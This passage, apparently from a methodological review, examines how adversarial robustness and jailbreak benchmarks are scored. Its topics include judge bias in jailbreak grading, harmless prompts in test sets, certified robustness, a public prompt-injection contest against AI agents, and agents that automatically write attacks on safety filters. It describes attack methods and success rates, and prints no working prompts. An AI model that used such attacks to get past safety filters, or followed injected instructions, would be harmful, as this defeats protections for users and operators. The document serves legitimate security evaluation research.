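| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Human annotators | 27.1% | 28.2% |

The entries in each column are different graders' results for the same responses, yet the highest success rate for Qwen2.5 is almost 25 times the lowest. The three smallest graders classified most of the compliant responses as evasive. Many of the attacks present the request as fiction or history, and Bin Safi thinks these graders judged the responses by their style and overlooked their content.

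Measuring a judge's agreement with a reference grader, the usual check, would not have caught this. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, on 78% of Gemma's responses, although it never found a success. Gemini had classed 71.6% of those responses as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed almost as often. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses a judge put in each category, which takes no extra work and makes a judge that never finds a success easy to spot.

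All eight graders rated Qwen2.5 as more compliant than Gemma, though they disagreed hugely about the rates. Their agreement supports the ranking but isn't enough to establish it, because they may all have missed more of Gemma's compliant responses than of Qwen2.5's. The human annotators found no such difference between the models. Their results don't refute the ranking, because their samples were small, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and they used slightly different categories.

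The bias depends on the judge, its instructions and the responses, so neither study shows that published success rates are generally too high or too low. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) sensibly treats every combination of a model and a set of instructions as a separate judge. Newer judges still have this problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on each of two models.

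Some of the disagreement is about what should count. If someone asks how to steal card details and the model explains how to protect them, the response could count as a refusal or an evasion. When Bin Safi settled this question for Claude Opus 5's grades, the share of responses that weren't refusals rose by 8.9 points. Greater accuracy can't settle such a question, because the answer is part of $s$.

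### Test prompts that break no policy

A success rate also means little if the model had no reason to refuse. JailbreakRadar's 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, are meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. But even when the prompts were left unaltered, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across the models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. The adult content category, for example, includes a request for tips on using dating apps. They compared all ten prompts in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly permitted for two. Many of the borderline prompts ask whether the model can help with something but do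 not ask it to help.

Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks in this category succeed more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The evidence for that is poor, because only between one and eight of the ten prompts test the ban, depending on how we treat the borderline ones. This count relies on one team's reading of the policy. A stricter reader might accept all eight, but the other two would still be invalid.

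Harmless prompts in a benchmark can affect how models rank, even when every model faces the same prompts, because models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. Suppose 30% of the prompts are harmless, and two models each comply with 20% of the rest. If one model answers all the harmless prompts and the other refuses half of them, their attack success rates are 44% and 29%. The second model looks safer only because it refuses more harmless requests.

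The difference in this example is realistic. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful goals with a harmless request on the same subject. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. They flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. A stricter limit would be better, but publishing the refusal rate next to the attack success rate at least lets readers see the trade-off.

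Harmful prompts can still differ in how much they test. Mazeika and colleagues removed goals that many people might have for good reasons, and checked how easily an attacker could do without the model. One of them took 20 goals from each of three collections and spent ten minutes per goal searching Google. The searches succeeded for 50% of the goals from AdvBench and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, two older collections, but for none of the HarmBench goals that come with their own background material.

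The choice of prompt collection also affects the score. Bin Safi used the same model, attacks and judge for two collections, and found that 58.1% of responses to prompts based on MaliciousInstruct were not refusals, compared with 42.8% for AdvBench. Part of the gap arose because the collections cover a different mix of subjects, and after adjusting for that, the remaining gap was not clearly larger than chance would produce.

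Comparisons between categories are weaker still, because nobody has made the sets of prompts equally difficult. This applies, for example, when a platform reports that a model is more vulnerable to requests about hate speech than to requests about fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest one case where such a comparison would make sense: when the prompts are a sample of what users ask. The difference would then show which kind of harmful request the model complies with more often in actual use.

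### Is harm too vague to benchmark?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues doubt that better benchmarking alone can solve these problems. In *Position* (revised 2026), they argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers, and that another decade of research may produce little real progress.

They see problems of definition beyond the vagueness of "harmful". Image attacks need a perturbation budget so that the correct label stays the same, but a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. It is also unclear which harmful outputs count as successes, since a model that repeats a harmful text at the user's request shows no new weakness if the user supplied the text.

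The lack of a limit also makes the problem harder to solve. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a much poorer guide, and people still find the worst prompts more reliably than automated searches do. A platform that runs only automated attacks may therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable models are, by an amount that varies between models.

Rando and colleagues warn that if a defence filters the model's output with something similar to the judge used for evaluation, it can score almost perfectly and still let through every harmful response that the judge fails to recognise. Chao and colleagues forbid submissions from using JailbreakBench's own judge, but a filter with similar training might make the same mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice. One well-known jailbreak template works for 90% of goals on Vicuna but for none on the GPT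 models, probably because OpenAI had blocked that template. The 0% success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the GPT models resist other attacks.

*Position* discusses several reasonable objections to this pessimism. Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Preventing jailbreaks may also be simpler than classifying images correctly, since some outputs should never appear in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that models have improved mostly in average cases, while determined attackers still succeed, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

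Their argument applies less to tasks like those in AgentDojo, where the attacker wants the model to take a particular action, such as sending an email, and software can check whether it did. This largely removes the judge's errors. The remaining difficulties are how hard the attacker searched and how realistic the simulated office is. For such goals, success rates on different models can be compared much as they can for image classifiers.

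For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues suggest working on narrower problems with exact rules, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length. That would give researchers a shared limit on attacks, like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes for images, and make defences easier to compare. It would also bring back the old objection that real attackers don't have to respect the limit. A model that fails the restricted test is vulnerable in practice too, but one that passes may still fail against a longer prefix.

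## Do a platform's findings hold for other data, other models and later attacks?

A benchmark can score all its models correctly and still be a poor guide to others. Its builders test what they can get, usually models with published code, on widely used datasets. When Croce and colleagues first described RobustBench, its leaderboards for ℓ∞ changes had 63 entries for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. Every network it offered for download was a variant of the residual network. General findings about "adversarial training" or "detectors" concern many more models, most of them untested.

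### What error bars leave out

The error bars in a benchmark table usually reflect only the choice of test pictures. Suppose a platform averages robust accuracy over $m$ defences drawn at random from a population, and tests each on its own $n$ pictures. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the spread of true robust accuracy between defences and $\sigma_I$, which is at most 50 points, is the spread between pictures. With ten defences, a $\sigma_D$ of 20 points and 10,000 pictures each, the choice of defences contributes a standard error of 6.3 points. The choice of pictures contributes less than 0.2. (If all the defences share the same pictures, this can rise to 0.5.) Adding more pictures does nothing about the 6.3 points.

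Findings are also easier to generalise from a random sample of models, but researchers may be more likely to release models that work well. No formula can correct for this without information about the unreleased models.

Similar models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. If $m$ models come in families of $k$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the $m$ models provide about as much evidence as $m/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, a hundred models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 18 independent models.

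To support a general claim about adversarial training, researchers would first have to define which methods it covers, for example all those published at major conferences in a given period. They would then draw methods at random from that list, use each to train several kinds of network on several kinds of dataset, and report any they couldn't get to work. The sample size would be the number of methods drawn, however many networks they trained with each. In a study of detectors, they would also have to vary the classifier each detector protects and compare the detectors at equal false-alarm rates.

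A random sample of detectors would need to be fairly large to support a general conclusion about them. If someone drew three at random, the number DEEPSEC included, and broke them all, the share of breakable detectors in the population could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If they drew thirteen and broke them all, that lower bound would be 79%. Both calculations apply only to existing detectors.

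### The same question asked of 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models. When their results disagreed with earlier work, they repeated the analysis on models like those in the original study. This separates the effect of model choice from other differences between the studies.

Earlier work had found that models which resist adversarial attacks also cope better with ordinary image damage, such as heavy compression. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 on a similar set of models, but no significant correlation across all 326 models. An earlier study of three network designs had found that adversarial training improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. This also held on similar models, but calibration got slightly worse on a wider set of 11 model pairs. The evidence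 that it gets worse is weak, and the two comparisons used slightly different measures of calibration, but three designs are too few to support a general claim of improvement.

The 326 models aren't a random sample either. Up to 57 come from three versions (A1, A2 and A3) of one training recipe. These models score well on the study's adversarial test but very poorly on damaged pictures, which lowers the correlation. A different mixture of models could restore it.

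### When nearly every model scores zero

Hesse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness with two simple attacks, FGSM and PGD. They decided against AutoAttack because it reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1. This is a floor effect, where a test is too hard to distinguish the weakest models. The average score, as a share of each model's ordinary accuracy, was 0.20 under the simple attacks and 0.04 under AutoAttack, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

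This distorted the overall ranking, which adds up how many standard deviations each model is above or below the average on each property. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained model with a score of 0.65 is about 20 standard deviations above the average, enough to outweigh its results on all the other properties. The top five models under AutoAttack were all adversarially trained, whereas none of the top five under the simple attacks were.

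The simple attacks spread the scores out, but it isn't clear that the spread reflects robustness:

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, compared with A1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Standard, compared with self-supervised | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 training appears to make models far more robust, and starting from self-supervised training (learning from pictures without labels) appears to help too. Under AutoAttack, the first advantage shrinks to 0.02 and the second disappears. The two tests probably used different perturbation budgets, since adversarially trained models did better under AutoAttack even though it should be the stronger attack. If AutoAttack had the smaller budget, the A1 models' drop is even more striking, and they probably resist simple attacks without being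 robust.

Hesse and colleagues report that almost none of their other conclusions would change under AutoAttack. Still, if models have almost no robustness at a given budget, scores near zero are correct. Keeping the strong attack and reducing the budget would be a better way to separate such models.

### From CIFAR-10 to other pictures

The ranking of defences on one dataset only roughly predicts their ranking on another. Nine training methods appear on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards of RobustBench with the same network and no extra training images, leaving out one method that has several versions. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards for these methods is 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the six methods that do best on CIFAR-10, it is −0.09. The method that ranks first of the nine on CIFAR-10, with 58.04% robust accuracy, ranks sixth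 on CIFAR-100, with 30.35%.

The six best methods are less than two points apart on both datasets, and each score has a margin of error of about one point, so their order may be largely chance. The other three come last on both, in the same order. CIFAR-10 therefore seems to separate strong methods from weak ones reliably, at least for this network, but the top scores are too close to show which strong method is best.

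Comparisons between kinds of network transfer less well. XCiT is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of small patches. The largest XCiT model is about level with a large residual network on CIFAR-100 (35.1% and 34.6%) but almost seven points behind it on CIFAR-10 (57.6% and 64.2%). A smaller pair of models shows the same pattern, so somebody who looked only at CIFAR-10 would probably underrate XCiT. However, the two kinds of network had different extra training data, which may have suited one dataset better than the other.

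ImageNet differs more from CIFAR-10, with larger pictures and 1,000 categories. RobustBench also halves the ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, to 4/255, so a change in ranking between the two datasets could come from the data or from the smaller budget.

Picture size alone may affect results. AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' undefended network on 100% of ImageNet pictures at both 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, but the share of attacks that also escaped their detector fell from 11.0% to 4.3%. For C&W and DeepFool, that share stayed near 50%. Doubling a picture's width and height gives the detector four times as many colour values to analyse. Lorenz and colleagues argued that results on small pictures don't generalise, because AutoAttack becomes less effective as resolution increases. Their experiment is evidence that larger pictures make AutoAttack easier to detect, but it can't show whether they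 make adversarially trained networks more or less robust, because the network had no such training and the success rate was already at its maximum.

### PRBench and random noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, drew general conclusions from 229 models, which they trained with 13 methods on ten network designs and seven datasets. Their main measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model classifies a picture correctly after random noise has altered it:

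$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is noise drawn at random within a radius $\gamma$, rather than a worst case chosen by an attacker. Some training methods are designed specifically for probabilistic robustness, for example by adding random noise to the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually gives higher probabilistic robustness than these methods, although it is designed for a different goal. They cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be limited practical need for separate methods.

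However, they average PR only over pictures that the model classified correctly without noise, which excludes more pictures for models with lower ordinary accuracy. Multiplying this average by ordinary accuracy gives the chance that the model is right both with and without noise. The last two columns of the table show this product for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD is a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced.

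| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Right both times at 0.03 | Right both times at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

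On PRBench's measure, PGD training beats standard training at both noise levels, 0.03 and 0.12. As a share of all pictures, standard training is nine points ahead at 0.03 and far behind at 0.12. Training with Gaussian noise is also nine points ahead of PGD training at 0.03 and is level with it at 0.12. DEEPSEC's comparison of LLC and ILLC had a similar flaw, because each percentage came from a different set of pictures.

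Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified pictures because a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer isn't usefully robust. But that is a good reason to count these pictures as failures rather than leave them out. They quote a paper that says the robustness of a misclassified picture should be 0.

The number of models makes the evidence look broader than it is. Crossing all the methods, networks and datasets would give 910 combinations, so the 229 models cover at most about a quarter of them. The comparison also includes six versions of adversarial training and only a handful of methods aimed at random noise, three of which differ only in the type of noise. Zhang and colleagues tried to include every such method, so PRBench is close to a complete survey of what existed in 2025, but it isn't a sample of what researchers could develop.

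PRBench supports the claim that adversarially trained models usually keep their correct answers under random noise, even well beyond the radius used in training. The evidence for the bold hypothesis is weaker. On CIFAR-10, standard training would give more correct answers than adversarial training under slight noise, and it took a tenth of the time per pass through the data.

### Where the gains on CIFAR-10 came from

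In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a 2024 model. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%, so the record rose by almost 30 points in six years.

About half of this gain required neither more data nor a larger network. With the network that Madry and colleagues used and no extra pictures, the best method reached 58.04% in 2022, a gain of 14 points. The remaining 15.7 points came with larger networks and extra training pictures, mostly made by image generators. Without extra pictures, the best result on any network rose only from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024, while the overall record rose by almost eight points. Better methods may also have contributed to the later gains, since researchers seeking the record had little reason to train without extra pictures.

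Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the current leader, measured the effect of scale directly. They trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

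According to the formula, the 2023 model to beat, which scored 70.69%, was too large for its computing budget. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same budget, reached 71.59%. A larger network and a larger budget, with 300 million synthetic pictures, then raised the score to 73.71%. So about 0.9 points of the three-point gain came from using the same amount of computation better, and 2.1 from using more.

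The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, at about $10^{30}$ operations. The current leader used somewhat over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of hundreds of millions, and the exact limit is very uncertain. But Bartoldson and colleagues found a possible reason for a limit. Three members of their team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures that the leading model got wrong. They judged 727 to be invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed what its label said. In some, the attack had made a different object appear.

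The standard budget is therefore too large for about 7% of the test pictures when the target is this model. The study is small, but it suggests that a budget can become less suitable as models improve, because an attacker may have to change what a picture shows to fool a robust network. Leaving out the invalid pictures would raise the model's accuracy to 79.49%, but this figure isn't comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard because nobody checked the other models' mistakes in the same way.

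### Have defences become fitted to the test?

After years of use, defences could have become fitted to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 or to AutoAttack itself. The evidence about the pictures is fairly reassuring. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several variants of CIFAR-10, including a newly collected test set, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too. All the scores on the original could still be a few points too high, because an error shared by all the models wouldn't show up in a correlation.

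MALT, an attack published in 2024, lowered the score of the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard only from 42.67% to 42.66%, and that of a smaller network from the same paper from 38.83% to 38.77%. Both are adversarially trained networks from 2023, when AutoAttack had been the standard test for years. The small drops are some evidence that the networks don't owe much of their scores to fitting AutoAttack's weaknesses, though MALT may have the same weaknesses.

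The problem seems much worse for unusual added components, such as MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE. Their apparent gains under AutoAttack disappeared under attacks better suited to them. With so few cases, it's hard to say how common this is.

Attacks can also overfit to defences. Croce and colleagues suspect that some already overfit to TRADES and the model of Madry and colleagues, because researchers have tried so many attacks on these two defences. A new attack that beats the record on them by a few hundredths of a point may be no better than older attacks on other defences.

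## What evidence beyond its own attack suite can a platform use?

A platform's own results don't show how many adversarial examples its attack suite has missed. The platform can get some idea by comparing those results with outside evidence, such as mathematical proofs, competitions between human attackers, and software that writes new attacks.

### Proofs that no attack can succeed

Certified robustness supplies the lower bound $C$ that attacks can't. For the same model, test pictures and threat model, the true robust accuracy $R$ lies between $C$ and an attack's upper bound $U$:

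$$C \le R \le U.$$

For each picture that the model classifies correctly, researchers try to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. $C$ is the share of all test pictures for which they succeed.

One method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each signal in the network can then take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within those pixel ranges can make the model misclassify the picture. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess grows with each layer, so the proof can fail even when the model is robust. Exact versions avoid this but need far more computation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that proposes an automated testing framework, reserves them for networks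 with fewer than a million parameters.

Randomised smoothing works with larger networks but changes the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class has a probability $p$ of more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

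$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=90\%$, the picture is safe up to $r=0.32$. The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, which limits what they can prove. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, so $r$ can't exceed 0.62.

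A useful certificate also requires a network that classifies noisy pictures accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ1 changes of up to 0.5. With uniform noise, a network trained on noisy pictures reaches 69.8%, while one with ordinary training reaches 10.2%, about the same as guessing. A platform therefore can't expect useful certificates for every submitted model.

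A third method builds the network so that a small change to the input can change its scores only slightly. If the output never changes by more than the input does, measured in ℓ2 distance, and the top score leads the next-highest by $m$, then no change to the image shorter than $m/\sqrt2$ can alter the predicted class. For example, a lead of 0.6 is enough for a budget of 108/255.

*LipNeXt* (2026) compares several networks of this kind on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, the older network AOL Large has the highest certified accuracy, 49.0%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 71.6%, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy because an attack is allowed to leave a picture unchanged. True robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 22.6 points apart. A real attack would probably narrow the gap a lot. For the model in 92nd place on RobustBench, where AutoAttack supplies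 the upper bound, the gap is 0.4 points.

Another network, SLL X-Large, has a certified accuracy of 47.1% and an ordinary accuracy of 73.3%. AOL Large has the higher certified accuracy, but the two networks' ranges from certified to ordinary accuracy overlap almost completely, so either could be more robust. A ranking by certified accuracy can therefore place a robust model too low because its robustness is hard to prove. Rankings based on attacks can err in the other direction when a weak model is hard to attack.

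The proofs also cover fairly small changes. An ℓ2 budget of 108/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by just under 2 levels, while RobustBench's best-known threat model allows 8. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, the CIFAR-10 model with the best accuracy under attack (about 74%) has no certificate. Without one, its true robust accuracy is only known to be between 0% and 74%.

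Larger networks don't necessarily improve certified accuracy. When *LipNeXt* scaled up its networks with extra training data, ordinary accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. More data does help, although *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a finding that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy. The software that produces the proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

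Where a certificate exists, though, it covers every attack within the threat model, which no number of failed attacks can do.

### What an open competition measures

A competition can find attacks that a platform's builders didn't think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan AI's platform. Participants attacked AI agents (language models that can use tools) in 44 simulated scenarios, for example by trying to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models whose names the organisers hid. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these attempts succeeded.

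All 22 models failed repeatedly in each of the 44 scenarios. This supports a general conclusion, limited to the models and scenarios tested, that none of the models could reliably resist determined attackers in any scenario. The conclusion holds even if only a small share of attacks succeeded.

The rates are harder to interpret. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper's average success rate is 12.7%. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and a session may contain several attempts, which probably explains part of the difference. The average was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. In an indirect attack, the agent reads the attacker's text in a document or other data. Indirect attacks had higher success rates in all three categories where people tried both, so the mix of categories doesn't fully explain the gap.

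Comparing models is harder because participants chose which ones to focus on. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded total successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Participants who wanted many quick successes had a reason to concentrate on weak models, even without knowing the models' names.

Suppose two models are equally robust, and beginners succeed on 2% of attempts against either while experts succeed on 10%. If beginners make 80% of the attempts on the first model and experts make 80% of those on the second, the success rates are 3.6% and 8.4%. The second model looks more than twice as vulnerable, and having more participants wouldn't correct this. Assigning models to participants at random or comparing each person's results across models would help.

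The timing of a model's entry can also affect its results. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, which Zou and colleagues say may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then, participants had presumably worked out good attacks on other models.

The judging may also have raised the rates. An automated judge made the first decision, and human experts reviewed appeals. Participants had good reason to appeal rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so false successes were more likely to remain than wrongful rejections.

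Other contests have different rules, so a lower success rate in one of them wouldn't show that agents had become safer. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each scenario and counted an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task, a condition they didn't apply to their automated attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public competition that added agents that write code or operate a computer, and required participants to conceal their attacks.

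Zou and colleagues also report that robustness has little relation to a model's size or capability, but their evidence for this is weak. They found that transferred attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, but discounted this correlation because some similarly capable models differed a lot in robustness. With about 20 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.44 in either direction to be clearly more than chance, so the data couldn't rule out a moderate relation. Models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

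The organisers turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark called ART and replayed them on 19 models. Most models, including ones that hadn't been in the contest, failed within 10 queries in nearly every scenario. A high success rate for replayed attacks is strong evidence of vulnerability. But if the attacks almost never succeed against a future model, it may only have learned to resist these particular attacks.

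Findings about current agents also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a benchmark in which attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are far below the ART results from 2025. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios and attacks, but general claims about AI agents based on the 2025 contest need retesting.

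### Can software write adaptive attacks?

A contest with 2,000 people is too expensive to repeat for every new defence. Adapting attacks to each defence automatically would be cheaper, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They sorted the reusable pieces of existing adaptive attacks into three groups: search algorithms, loss functions, and changes to the network such as bypassing a layer. Their program tries combinations of these pieces on each defence and keeps the best. A search like this could have tested SABRE with and without the BPDA wrapper, and so avoided the error in SABRE's original evaluation.

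On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were similar or stronger. Yao and colleagues still thought full automation was out of reach for discovering truly new attacks, so they disagreed with Tramèr and colleagues less than their results might suggest.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can carry out an entire attack on an image-classifier defence. An agent receives the defence's code and must alter 1,000 pictures within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Some of the defences were simplified and rewritten for a self-study course, and the rest are the original research code.

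| Attacker | Teaching examples broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Results on the teaching examples are a poor guide to results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does almost as well as Opus 4 on the teaching examples but less than half as well on real code. An automated attacker that breaks nearly every textbook defence may still miss most weaknesses in a platform's actual submissions.

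The failures are weak evidence about whether the defences are robust. In the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of 51 real defence implementations to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, found adversarial examples with a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11. So in 29 of its 40 failures, it never got as far as attacking the defence. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Some failures may also be correct results, since a truly robust defence would keep more than half of its accuracy under attack.

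The percentages don't estimate how many published defences are breakable, either, because the researchers chose defences that differed from one another and included only those whose code they could run. But the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a platform could easily run them on every submission. All these agents use models from mid-2025 or earlier, so agents with newer models would probably break more defences.

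*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents can also improve attacks on language models. An agent received the code and results of 33 existing methods and repeatedly wrote and tested new versions. Against a safety filter called GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agent hadn't seen. In two separate runs, the agent's methods reached 75% and 80%.

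These two figures are probably a little high. Each run produced 100 methods, and the table reports the one with the highest success rate on the test requests, so some of its lead may be luck. But the gap of about 30 points is too large for chance to easily explain, and the figure for existing methods is also the best of many.

In a second experiment, a method the agent had developed on unrelated models succeeded 100% of the time against a version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. This is good evidence that agents can write strong general attacks. It is less relevant to the 2020 claim, because the method wasn't designed for MetaSecAlign.

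Most of the improvement in both experiments came from recombining and tuning known techniques. Claude Opus 4.6's best error on the training task was 0.12 when it started with all 33 older methods and 2.12 when it started with only one. For now, these agents seem to do what Yao and colleagues' program did, but with much more freedom. Tramèr and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether software could adapt known attacks, but there is still little evidence that it can invent new kinds.

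A platform would also need more than one automated attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, where language models attack other models over several messages, the first message alone succeeded at most 1% of the time, and 15 rounds of adaptation raised this to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so where the gap was largest, the best one missed at least 58% of the possible successful attacks.

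### What to publish with the scores

Talluri lists eight assumptions on which research in this field relies, he argues, without having tested them:

| Assumption | Talluri's risk rating |
|---|---|
| A fixed attack suite represents safety | High |
| Average robustness is close to worst-case robustness | High |
| RDI, a quick robustness measure that needs no attack, works beyond convolutional networks | Medium to high |
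| Success on teaching examples predicts success on real systems | Medium |
| One random draw is enough to test a randomised defence | Medium |
| Continued training on new attacks keeps a deployed model robust | Medium |
| TRADES gives stable robustness with its default settings | Medium |
| Models on a leaderboard match the published code | Low to medium |

The list is useful for questioning any platform, but calling its assumptions "untested" is too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* tested the fourth assumption and found it false, and Dai and colleagues did the same for the second. Talluri also attributes the second to Croce and Hein, whose AutoAttack takes the worst case on every picture.

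Talluri's own experiments are less convincing than the list. The abstract reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results section that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from ℓ∞ robustness to the worst case. Talluri also claims that his framework detects 92% of gradient-masking cases, but he chose the detection threshold to reach that figure on the same 12 cases. Even without this tuning, detecting 11 of 12 cases would be compatible with a true rate as low as 62%.

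A more basic problem is that the detection method's main signal treats a large average gradient as a sign of masking, whereas the classic form of masking makes the gradient vanish. A rounding layer like the one that could fool AutoAttack would therefore pass this check. The framework flags a model only when two of its three signals are triggered, and a second signal also depends on the gradient, so the framework would probably miss this defence. Its overall security score also uses the mean attack success rate, despite Talluri's warning about averages. All the tests use CIFAR-10, and he acknowledges that other datasets and models remain to be tried.

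A platform can address several of the assumptions by stating exactly which threat model, data and kinds of model each score covers, and how much effort went into the attacks. For defences that block suspicious behaviour, it should also report how often they block ordinary users' legitimate actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of agents leave out these false alarms. A defence that stops 95% of attacks would be impractical if it also blocked 40% of legitimate actions.

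The platform should also publish the outcome of each attack on each input in each run. Readers could then calculate the worst case for each image, or notice that one percentage comes from 134 images and another from 1,000. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, for example, has a searchable log for every pairing of defence and agent. Such logs are useful because summaries can contain mistakes. The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint gives the number of real defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as 6 in one place and 9 in another.

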